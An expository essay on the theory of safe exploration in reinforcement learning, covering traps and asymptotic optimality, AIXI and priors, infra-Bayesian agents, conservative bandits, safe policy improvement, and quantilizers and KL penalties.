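An agent that randomizes can do better. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents Inq, which is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon doesn't keep growing. Inq considers expeditions of every length, which are the plans it expects to teach it the most about which environment it is in. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the next step of it. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so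 there is only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring goes to zero. It still explores often enough to find anything that matters, because an event can occur infinitely often even as its probability shrinks to zero, as when an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t.

Thompson sampling, a much older method, draws one environment at random from the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for it over one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that its expected shortfall goes to zero in any countable class that contains the true environment. They also show that it isn't strongly optimal, and they leave open whether it is weakly optimal. (Cohen and colleagues later list it as a weakly optimal agent.)

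Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, reach nearly the same goal without any model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that would follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but it also takes random actions at a constant rate forever. Its shortfall eventually stays below any chosen ε, provided the predictors it considers include the correct one for its own behavior. They also repair an earlier proof for a related agent, Self-AIXI, by having it take random actions at a constant rate too.

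### Why an agent that destroys itself passes

Like the agent in the pit, an agent that destroys itself on its first step counts as optimal afterwards. Suppose we change only Inq's first action, to pressing a red button. In some computable environments the button destroys the agent and makes every later reward zero, so its shortfall is zero from step 2 on. In environments where the button is harmless, Inq starts one step late, and its shortfall still goes to zero. The altered agent is therefore still strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

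Lattimore and Hutter were aware of this problem and write that it seems unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

Reckless agents can be asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues prove that careful agents can't be in sufficiently difficult environments, so asymptotic optimality may not be a useful test. Their theorem is worse for safety than the failure of regret bounds, because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement.

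### The theorem that optimal explorers end up destroyed or incapacitated

The theorem assumes that, in the true environment, no sequence of actions has a value that approaches 1, the maximum. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven assumption. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but it can't reach a point after which its reward is close to the maximum on nearly every step.

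This implies a "try everything" lemma. For any plan that a computer can carry out, any recognizable situation that keeps recurring, and any number of steps m, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow the plan for m steps from that situation infinitely often.

For example, a warehouse robot might keep passing the top of a staircase without ever driving down it. A second possible environment is identical to the real one until the robot drives down the stairs, after which the robot receives the maximum reward forever. This environment belongs to the class because a computer could simulate it, and it is consistent with everything the robot has observed.

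If the robot never drives down the stairs, its experience is the same in both environments, and by the No Heaven assumption the value of its policy stays below 1 by some fixed amount. But in the second environment, driving down has a value of 1. The robot's shortfall there never goes to zero, so it must try the stairs to be asymptotically optimal.

If the agent survives and finds no reward, the same argument applies to an environment in which the *second* descent leads to heaven, then the third, and so on. The agent therefore can't stop trying after any finite number of failures. The proof extends to longer plans one step at a time. If the agent keeps completing the first m − 1 steps of a plan, it keeps arriving one step away from a possible heaven, so it must also keep taking the last step.

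As a child, one of the three authors also wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't think it likely, but he saw that he could only find out by jumping, and that he might be missing a great deal.

Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if a recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least a fixed positive probability p. By the lemma, the agent follows that plan infinitely often. Its chance of avoiding the event through n separate attempts is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. This proves the theorem that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

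The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents. The event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that the situations from which it is accessible no longer take up a positive share of the agent's time.

The proof doesn't depend on what the event is. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to bring about its destruction. The event could also be the agent injuring a bystander or erasing a hospital's records.

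### What "incapacitated" means

Cohen and colleagues say that an agent is incapacitated if its destruction has become inaccessible. They admit that the word doesn't fit every case, since a chess program that can't destroy itself has lost nothing. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, can hardly lose every means of destroying itself without losing most of its other abilities. Staff at mental hospitals, for example, know that even a pen can be dangerous to a patient.

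That argument is plausible for an agent with wide powers, but it is not part of the proof. The theorem also allows an event to become inaccessible because the environment gets safer. If the warehouse owner permanently walls off the staircase and removes every other hazard, the robot can no longer wreck itself. It is then "incapacitated" in the formal sense, though it can still do its job.

The robot can't get the same result just by deciding to avoid the stairs. As long as some plan would take it back there with a fixed chance of success, the lemma implies that it will eventually follow that plan. Someone or something has to make the stairs unreachable before the robot tries them.

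### How far the theorem reaches

The proof requires an agent that treats every computable environment as possible, including absurd ones in which the thousandth fall down the stairs leads to paradise. If the designer tells the agent that falls never lead to paradise, the agent can rule out those environments, and the proof no longer applies to falls. It still applies to every other dangerous plan the designer forgot to exclude. An agent that weighs environments by their probability may stop exploring, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it also isn't asymptotically optimal.

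Restricting the class of environments does not by itself protect the agent. In deterministic MDPs with a known number of states, one trial shows what an action does in a given state, so the agent has no reason to repeat an experiment. But as long as there is a state it hasn't seen, an untried action might lead there and to the maximum reward. An optimal agent that keeps returning to the same state must therefore try that action once, and a single trial can be fatal. To be safe, the agent needs either a class without traps or information about where the traps are.

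The No Heaven assumption matters less than one might expect. It fails if the designers give the agent nearly the maximum reward forever. An agent that could recognize this would have no reason to keep exploring, which Cohen and colleagues liken to freezing its policy. They add that their conclusions hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even where the assumption fails, because these agents try everything anyway.

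The theorem also doesn't specify when the disaster will happen. Suppose an agent's chance of a fatal experiment at step t is 1/(100t). Its destruction is certain in the long run, but it has about an 81% chance of surviving a billion steps and a 50% chance of surviving 10³⁰. At a billion steps per second, 10³⁰ steps would take more than 2,000 times the present age of the universe. An engineer could reasonably ignore such a danger.

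Other agents face the danger early. Kim and Lee require AIQI to act at random on at most one step in 1,000 to get its shortfall below 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose it acts at random at exactly that rate, and one of its four actions is always fatal. Even if it never chooses that action on purpose, it takes it with probability 0.00025 per step, so it has only about an 8% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. A lower rate of random actions would delay the fatal action but not prevent it.

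Cohen and colleagues also ran a small experiment, testing Inq, Thompson sampling and another explorer, BayesExp, in simulated 10-by-10 grids. Each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The three agents explored until they fell into traps, and a fourth agent that left exploration to a mentor did better. This result is unsurprising with so many unmarked traps, and it is weak evidence about how long such agents would last where traps are rare or easy to recognize.

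### Guarantees for environments without traps

If every environment in the class is recoverable, an agent can still achieve much of the original goal, even outside finite MDPs. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in this case. They can't give a general rate at which the average regret falls, because their class is too broad.

Leike and colleagues' result depends on how the agent discounts future reward. Suppose that after the worst possible behavior, the agent needs 10 steps without reward to return to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses 65% of the value during the detour, whatever its age. The environment therefore doesn't satisfy their condition, which requires this loss to shrink toward zero as the agent ages. They suggest a discount under which the agent looks further ahead as it gets older,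 with a horizon that grows roughly like the square root of time. The agent then loses about 5% of the value if the same detour begins at step 10,000, and 0.5% at step 1,000,000. The horizon must grow more slowly than time, or the agent may keep spending a fixed share of its life on exploration.

In finite MDPs, regret can stay sublinear even if the environment changes. Jaksch and colleagues let the rewards and transition probabilities change a limited number of times during a run, and restart UCRL2 at planned intervals so that it discards old data. Regret then grows like T to the power 2/3, which is faster than in an unchanging environment. The diameter has to stay below D throughout, so no change may create a trap.

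A designer can satisfy these conditions in a simulator, but the guarantee then covers only the simulator. If the agent keeps exploring after release, methods that were harmless in training can lead it into real traps. The designer can avoid this by freezing the learned policy, but the guarantee then depends on how well the simulator matches the world. Suppose the two differ at each step with probability at most η. Over T steps, the chance that the real run departs from the simulated one is at most η · T. If η is one in a million, this bound is 1% for 10,000 steps, but it reaches 100% for a million steps and so guarantees nothing. Estimating η near a trap by trial would require running the real system there, with real crashes.

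## The view that a good prior should replace the worst case

A designer who can't remove the traps from an environment can stop asking for a guarantee that holds in every environment. The agent gets a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in, and follows the Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected reward under that prior. This policy may do badly in environments that the prior makes improbable enough.

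Such an agent weighs the danger of an experiment against its likely benefit. Suppose a familiar action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, while an untried action either gives 1 forever or fails. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. If failure means one step without reward before the agent returns to the familiar action, failing still has a value of 0.45, so the agent tries the new action if the chance of success is above 1 in 11. If failure means a trap that gives 0 forever, the agent tries the action only if the chance is above 1 in 2. An optimistic agent such as UCRL2 would try it in both cases.

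Even so, the Bayes-optimal agent may accept a 49% risk of a permanent trap, because it counts a trap only as lost reward. A designer who wants more caution has to lower the reward in the trap. If that reward is −10 per step, the agent accepts only risks below about 4.5%.

### AIXI and Hutter's theorems

Since the no-free-lunch theorems give no reason to prefer one prior to another, the designer must assume something about the world. The best-known proposal is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 by extending Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. Its prior gives every computable environment a weight of about 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment with a 20-bit shortest program therefore starts with about 1,000 times the weight of one with a 30-bit shortest program. AIXI updates the weights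 as it observes the results of its actions, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, although some do better in particular environments. AIXI also needs no special rule for exploration, because it tries something new only if it expects the information to be useful, and it stops exploring once it is certain enough. No computer can run AIXI, so it serves as a standard of comparison rather than a design.

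*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) proved two theorems about Bayes-optimal policies. They apply to any countable class of environments and any prior that gives each environment some weight.

Bayes-optimal policies are provably Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher average reward under the prior, but the Bayes-optimal policy already has the highest.

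The other theorem concerns "self-optimizing" policies, whose average reward per step approaches the best possible in every environment of the class as the planned lifetime grows. If any policy is self-optimizing for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is too. Hutter's example is the class of ergodic MDPs, where agents can recover from their mistakes. The theorem is the best argument for the Bayesian view, because the Bayesian agent achieves a worst-case guarantee of this kind whenever one is possible, and still has a sensible rule for choosing when traps make it impossible.

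The proof also limits the shortfall in any single environment. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest average shortfall under the prior. An environment with weight w contributes w times its shortfall to that average, so its shortfall is at most the average divided by w. The same division applies to risks. If an agent's chance of catastrophe averages 0.1% under the prior, its chance in an environment with a weight of 1% may be as high as 10%. In an environment with a weight of 0.1% or less, catastrophe could be certain. A 100-bit environment has a Solomonoff weight below 10⁻³⁰, so even a much lower average risk would give no guarantee there.

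### When exploring stops being worthwhile

Cohen and colleagues use a small example to show how a Bayesian agent decides when to stop exploring. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either gives a reward of 0 forever, or gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from step i on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the first case and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the probability that action 1 gives a reward from the beginning is 1/4. The discount factor is again 0.9.

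An agent that never explores has a value of 0.5. If it tries action 1 at step 0 and returns to action 0 after a failure, its value is

1/4 · 1 + 3/4 · 0.9 · 1/2 = 0.5875,

so it should explore.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The remaining possibilities had a total prior probability of 1/2 + 1/204, so the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103, or about 99%. If the agent tries again later, it has a value of at most 0.45 if action 1 never pays, and at most 1 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore at most

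102/103 · 0.45 + 1/103 · 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 it gets by staying with action 0. The agent never explores again.

It would have reached this point much earlier. After a failure at step k, the chance that action 1 will ever produce a reward is 1/(k + 3). From step 9 on, that chance is below 1 in 11, the threshold for an experiment that uses one step.

If action 1 starts to give reward at step 200, the agent misses half of the available reward for the rest of its life. It accepts this risk because it gave that environment a prior probability of only about 1 in 81,000. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep testing action 1. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI may also decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. They find this reasonable because agents that never stop exploring end up destroyed or incapacitated.

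### Agents that stop too early

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors*, proved that it is not, and extended the result to any fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key step was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They call this surprising because researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents handle exploration in a principled way.

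*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) traces the problem to discounting. An agent that values early rewards more has to start exploiting what it knows almost at once, while it still relies heavily on its prior, so it explores too little to correct the prior's errors. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but in general it doesn't learn what other actions would have led to.

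*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests adding an exploration method such as Thompson sampling. That restores asymptotic optimality, but it also makes the agent dangerous again, because it has to try everything. Leike and Hutter similarly object that BayesExp must take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

Orseau's theorem is therefore a weak objection for someone mainly concerned with safety. The harder problem is that the prior determines what the agent never tries, and a bad prior can stop it from exploring even where exploration is harmless.

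### Priors that make an agent obey out of fear

Leike and Hutter show that a bad prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy, however foolish. For each such policy, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that gives high probability to AIXI receiving the minimum reward forever if it deviates. The prior still gives some weight to every computable environment.

Suppose the policy is for a delivery robot to circle its depot, which earns 2% of the maximum reward. The designer starts with an ordinary mixture of all computable environments and adds one special environment, which behaves exactly like the mixture while the robot circles but gives zero reward forever once the robot does anything else. The designer gives this special environment 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture.

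The robot now assigns a probability of about 99% to going to hell if it stops circling. Leaving the circle is worth at most about 0.0099, even if the ordinary mixture predicts the maximum reward, while circling is worth 0.02, so the robot keeps circling. Its observations can't change that probability, because the special environment and the ordinary mixture make the same predictions as long as it keeps circling. It would try something else only if it expected circling to yield 1% or less of the maximum reward.

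Leike and Hutter apply this to a task in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI predict only a third of the bits correctly, whereas random guessing would get half.

The prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length. For pure prediction, this choice matters little, since changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that no such result holds for AIXI, and that in a suitable language "do nothing" is almost the best policy.

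We can't exclude such languages just by requiring that programs from an ordinary language translate into them at little extra length, because in the robot's case the translation adds only 7 bits. Translating the other way also takes few bits if the policy is simple. We would also still have to choose the ordinary language, which raises the same problem. Leike and Hutter agree that dogmatic priors are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. They describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable set of probabilities that programming languages would assign to one another by simulating each other, but no such set exists.

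Dogmatic priors lose their effect where hell is impossible. In ergodic MDPs, the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages. Dogmatic priors also can't deter an agent that cares only about the next reward, since the threatened punishment comes later. In environments with traps, however, an agent can't safely test whether its fear is justified.

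A designer who had a safe policy could use that fear to make AIXI follow it except when the expected reward is very low. (The Golden Handcuffs agent, by comparison, changes AIXI's reward range.) But the safety would then come from the policy the designer chose, and AIXI's optimality would add nothing to that safety.

Leike and Hutter also prove that *every* policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy and any rival that sometimes acts differently, some computable environment leads both to the point where they first differ, then gives the rival the lowest possible reward from then on and the original policy the highest. The rival does worse there, so it can't be at least as good in every environment. Hutter's theorem is correct, but in this class the Pareto optimality it proves also holds for an agent that always takes a harmful action when one is available.

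Hutter's other theorem doesn't help either, because the class of all computable environments contains traps and no policy is self-optimizing for it. The remaining guarantee is that AIXI is optimal on average under its own prior. Kosoy (2023) argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that this isn't enough, because we live in one universe, and a good average over many possible ones doesn't show that the agent will do well in ours.

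Kosoy adds two practical objections. First, if there are traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it in reasonable time on all large problems. This is true even with a small number of deterministic environments. Second, the true environment may be missing from the prior, because a realistic agent can consider only environments that it has the computing power to handle, and the world contains people and other agents at least as complex as the agent. In that case w is zero, so Hutter's division by w gives no protection.

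### Sets of probability distributions

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is an attempt to handle missing environments by combining a prior with worst-case reasoning. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives an exact probability for everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. A hypothesis about the delivery robot might put the chance of destruction in the crowd between 0.5% and 2% per trip and leave the crowd's behavior otherwise unspecified. That hypothesis can be true even if the robot could never simulate the crowd.

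The agent may also have a prior over several such hypotheses. It then uses the prior to average over the hypotheses and assumes the worst distribution within each hypothesis's set. If every set contains only one distribution, it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple problems without states (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). In one test, it chooses between two levers. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism, which may be hostile, picks new probabilities within these limits at every step. The agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4.

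A Bayesian agent needs a prior to choose a lever. With a uniform prior it would also pull the second lever, but with a prior concentrated on the case of 0.7 and 0.4 it would pull the first and might average only 0.3. In the worst case, the first lever yields 0.5 less per step than the better choice, and the second yields 0.3 less. The second lever's worst case is better, but its regret is still linear. The infra-Bayesian agent won't switch even if the first lever has given higher rewards for a long time, because those rewards could be a lure.

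An agent that judges by the worst case can still risk catastrophe. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent faces the choice between Heaven and Hell. Its set includes both environments, and a safe action gives a reward of s per step. If s is above 1/2, the agent takes the safe action. If s is below 1/2 and the agent can randomize, it tosses a coin and accepts a 50% chance of Hell. As with an ordinary Bayesian agent, its caution depends on how much reward it could lose.

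### What the regret results cover

Infra-Bayesian regret is the gap between the most that any policy could guarantee under the true hypothesis and what the agent's policy guarantees under it. In the two-lever example, an agent that always pulls the second lever has no such regret, even when the first yields 0.7. The goal is to learn which hypothesis is true, so that this regret becomes small compared with the length of the run.

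In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proves upper bounds for IUCB, a learning algorithm, and lower bounds that limit how much any algorithm could improve on them. Each lever has an unknown set of distributions, and the agent knows only a class of possible sets. Pulling a lever doesn't change which levers the agent can pull later, so these problems contain no traps. Kosoy has also shown that agents can learn hypotheses with a finite number of states, provided that the agent can get from any state to any other even in the worst case. This condition is a stricter form of the assumption that the environment is recoverable.

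The method needs that assumption. An exact environment is a set with one distribution in it, so infra-Bayesian agents can't solve the Heaven or Hell problem either. Kosoy therefore lists traps as a separate unsolved problem, and attributes the difficulty to how theorists define guarantees, not to the agent. Kosoy hasn't settled what should replace regret in a world with traps. Other agents make the problem worse, because they remember what the agent did and it may have no way to erase their memories.

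### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues also tested how their agent behaves when one lever may be dangerous. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Each run takes place in a safe or a risky world. In a risky world, each pull of the better lever has a small chance of giving −1,000. The published regret figures imply that this chance is 1% and that a run has 100 pulls. The loss is a catastrophe, because 100 pulls can earn at most 100 points, but the lever isn't a trap in the strict sense, since the agent can switch after the loss.

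The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world. It considers both risky and non-risky worlds and assumes the worse of the two, but it uses an ordinary prior over which lever gives a reward more often. The two Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to being in a risky world, and that prior is either accurate or badly wrong. The "greedy" agent always takes the action with the highest expected reward, and the other uses Thompson sampling. Regret is measured against the best policy for an agent that knows which world it is in.

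| True share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
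| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

With an accurate prior, the greedy Bayesian agent does exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one in mostly risky worlds. The wrong prior raises its catastrophe rate from 4% to 65%. An agent that kept pulling the dangerous lever until its first disaster would have a 63% chance of a disaster within 100 pulls, so the misled agent seems to learn about the danger mainly by experiencing a disaster.

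The infra-Bayesian agent's caution lowers its reward when 99% of worlds are safe. Its median regret is 39.6 out of a possible 40, so it pulls the worse lever about 99 times in 100 and gets about 0.3 per pull when 0.7 was available. The greedy Bayesian agent has a median regret of only 0.4 in these worlds, with a catastrophe rate of 1.5%.

The experiment makes the Bayesian agents look more fragile than they need to be, because the wrong prior is extreme. If the chance of disaster is 1% per pull, the better lever has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10α, where α is the probability of a risky world. This falls below 0.3 once α exceeds 4%. A Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds a probability of 10% would therefore start cautiously, even though the true figure was 99%. With such large losses, a rough prior is enough as long as it gives risky worlds a non-negligible probability.

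The infra-Bayesian agent also depends on its designer's choice of hypotheses. It avoids the dangerous lever because Aryal and colleagues included risky worlds among those hypotheses. If they had left those worlds out, it would have pulled the lever as readily as the misled Bayesian agents did.

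## The view that an agent should never do much worse than a known baseline

Many learning agents take over work that an existing policy does tolerably well. For example, a company's current website brings in revenue, and the delivery robot has its quiet route. The designer can then keep the worst-case guarantee but lower the standard of comparison, promising only that the agent will never do much worse than the existing policy, or baseline. The agent can still improve on the baseline when the evidence allows.

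An agent can always meet this guarantee by following the baseline. It may also be the strongest guarantee possible. For example, in the Heaven or Hell problem with a safe action that gives a reward of 1/2 per step, no policy has a better worst case than always taking the safe action. A designer may also know from years of use how well the baseline performs, whereas a prior over environments is largely a guess.

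### Saving up before exploring

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a manager who wants to try new versions of a company's website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of revenue at any point. The paper models the versions as the levers, or "arms", of a multi-armed bandit, each with an unknown average reward. One arm is the default, with average reward μ₀. After every round t, the agent's total expected reward must be at least (1 − α) · μ₀ · t, where α is the fraction of revenue the company can afford to lose.

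The agent's budget is the amount by which its total exceeds this minimum. Each round on the default arm adds α · μ₀. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, so a default round adds 0.05. A round on a worthless arm removes 0.45, so the agent needs nine default rounds to offset it.

The Conservative UCB algorithm keeps a confidence interval for the average reward of each arm. In each round it first considers the arm whose interval has the highest upper end, as an optimistic agent would. It then calculates what the budget would be if every alternative it has pulled, including this one, were only as good as the bottom of its interval. If the result isn't negative, it pulls the arm. Otherwise it pulls the default. An untested arm might be worthless, so in this example the agent first tries an alternative in round 10.

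Exploring uses less of the budget as the agent learns. Once the bottom of an arm's interval passes 0.45, the agent can pull that arm without reducing its budget. With four alternatives and δ = 1/10,000, the simpler of Wu and colleagues' two interval formulas requires about 3,100 pulls to reach that point for an arm whose average reward is 0.6.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent always meets the constraint and its regret after n rounds is of order

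√(n · K · L) + K · L/(α · μ₀),

where K is the number of alternatives and L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the usual regret of an unconstrained algorithm, and the second is the extra cost of the constraint. Average regret therefore still goes to zero. A cruder method would be to stay on the default arm until the budget covers anything an ordinary algorithm could lose. That multiplies the main term by 1/(α · μ₀), which is 20 in the example.

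No algorithm can avoid the extra regret entirely. Wu and colleagues show that for some rewards it is at least of order K/(α · μ₀), even if the agent has to meet the constraint only at the end of the run. If an adversary chooses the rewards, their upper bound on the extra regret grows with 1/(α · μ₀)², and they don't know whether a better algorithm could reduce it.

Later work has made the constraint stricter. *Conservative Bandits* limits losses in expected reward, while *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the reward the agent actually receives. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action to earn at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's reward, so the agent can't use surplus reward from earlier rounds to offset a bad one. Before trying a new action, the agent must infer from other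 actions that it is good enough. This is possible in that paper's setting because the expected reward is a linear function of an action's known features.

### What a budget can't pay for

The two assumptions that Liaw and Plaut find in work on safe fallback actions, limited harm per step and a known margin, are essential here. If a single try could lose a million points, the agent in the example would need 20 million default rounds before it could take that risk. With no limit on the loss, it could never try anything. If α is zero, the budget never grows and the extra term in the regret bound is infinite. A company may be willing to risk 10% of its revenue while an agent learns, but a hospital could hardly accept 10% more deaths.

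Traps cause a further problem, because the method relies on the agent being able to return to the default. Suppose waiting gives a reward of 1/2 per step, a run lasts 10,000 steps and α is again 10%. After waiting for 9,000 steps, an agent has a total reward of 4,500, which is 90% of the baseline's total for the whole run. It can then enter Hell and still meet the constraint at every step. In a run with no fixed end, no allowed shortfall would be large enough to cover Hell, so an agent that couldn't rule out Hell would have to wait forever.

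Even without traps, going back to the baseline may not help right away, as *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out for environments with states. For example, a delivery robot that has ended up on the far side of town while experimenting has to drive back before the quiet route earns any reward.

### Improving a policy from records

A designer can avoid live experiments by using data recorded while the baseline was running, an approach called safe policy improvement. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) defines an algorithm as safe if the probability that it proposes a policy that performs below a chosen level is at most δ.

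In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), a new policy replaces the baseline only if the lower confidence bound on its gain over the baseline is above zero. Suppose a robot's new route has an estimated gain of 2 points per trip over its old one, with a standard error of 1. The 95% lower bound is about 0.36, so the robot switches. At 99% the bound is about −0.33, so it keeps the old route.

The records come from the baseline, so the designer must estimate how a different policy would have done. One technique, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely than the baseline to produce. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes an earlier method of this kind. That method trains a new policy on part of the data, mixes it with the baseline in different proportions, and uses the rest of the data to pick the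 mixture with the highest lower bound on performance.

In baseline bootstrapping, the designer sets a minimum count. If the records contain an action in some state fewer times than that, the new policy takes it there exactly as often as the baseline did. It uses the data to choose among the other actions. For example, if the minimum is 50 and the robot has turned left at some corner only three times, it will keep turning left there as rarely as before. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) restates the theorem that, with probability 1 − δ, the new policy is at most a small amount ζ worse than the baseline.

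Rare disasters also make confidence bounds on performance less useful. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, assumes nothing about the distribution of results except that they lie in a known range. If each run's result lies within a range of 100 points, 10,000 runs of the new policy itself give a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. If a possible disaster widens the range to a million points, the margin grows to about 12,000, and hardly any improvement could pass the test.

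A designer can get a tighter bound by assuming that the average result is normally distributed, but that bound may miss rare disasters. If one run in 10,000 ends in disaster, 1,000 recorded runs have a 90% chance of containing none. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* describes algorithms that rely on such approximations as only "semi-safe".

### Quantilizers

The methods above take the reward as given. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the quantilizer for cases where the reward leaves out something important. A q-quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by expected reward. It then picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it tends toward picking the highest-scoring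 action possible under that distribution.

Restricting the choice to a fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base. This holds however harm is assigned to actions, provided it is never negative, so the designer doesn't need to know what the reward leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives limits of 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01, and adds that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with the same limit on expected harm.

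Suppose the base policy causes a disaster in one decision in a million. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes one in at most one decision in 10,000. That may be acceptable for a single decision, but over 10,000 independent decisions the chance of at least one disaster could reach 63%, compared with 1% for the base policy. To guarantee a 1% risk over that many decisions, the designer would have to set q = 1, which makes the quantilizer simply imitate the base policy.

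The risk can increase further when harm comes from a combination of actions. If a disaster requires two particular actions in a row, quantilizing each with q = 0.1 can make the pair 100 times as likely. For ten actions in a row, the factor is 10 billion. The designer can quantilize whole plans instead, which brings the limit back to 1/q, but that factor applies to the base policy's risk over the entire plan. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

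The guarantee also depends on what the reward leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides the designer's true goal into a stated reward and a hidden part. The quantilizer has a useful guarantee if there is a limit to how good the hidden part can be, but not if it can be arbitrarily good or bad. For example, half of people's actions might have an unnoticed effect worth +1,000 and the other half one worth −1,000, for an average of zero. If the harmful half scores higher on the stated reward, a 0.5-quantilizer loses 1,000 with every action. Carey proves that without limits on the hidden part, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

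Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, the stated reward for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the reward maximizers on all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also clearly better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task where the guarantee applied. The quantilizers were trained on a few hundred to a few thousand human runs and only approximated the ideal ones, so these results provide little evidence about the theory.

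### Penalties for departing from an imitator

Developers of language models have used a related safeguard. They train a model to predict human text, then train it further with reinforcement learning while penalizing it for departing from the original model, or base policy. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the base policy, averaged over the new policy's actions. With a KL divergence of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), an agent can always do something that the base policy would do about once in 22,000 times.

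A limit on KL divergence is much looser than a quantilizer's limit. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats from its base policy, and it raises the chance of a disaster that is one in a million under that policy to at most one in 10,000. An agent limited only to a KL divergence of 4.6 nats can raise the chance of the same disaster to about 38%. A KL limit still excludes anything to which the base policy gives a probability of exactly zero.

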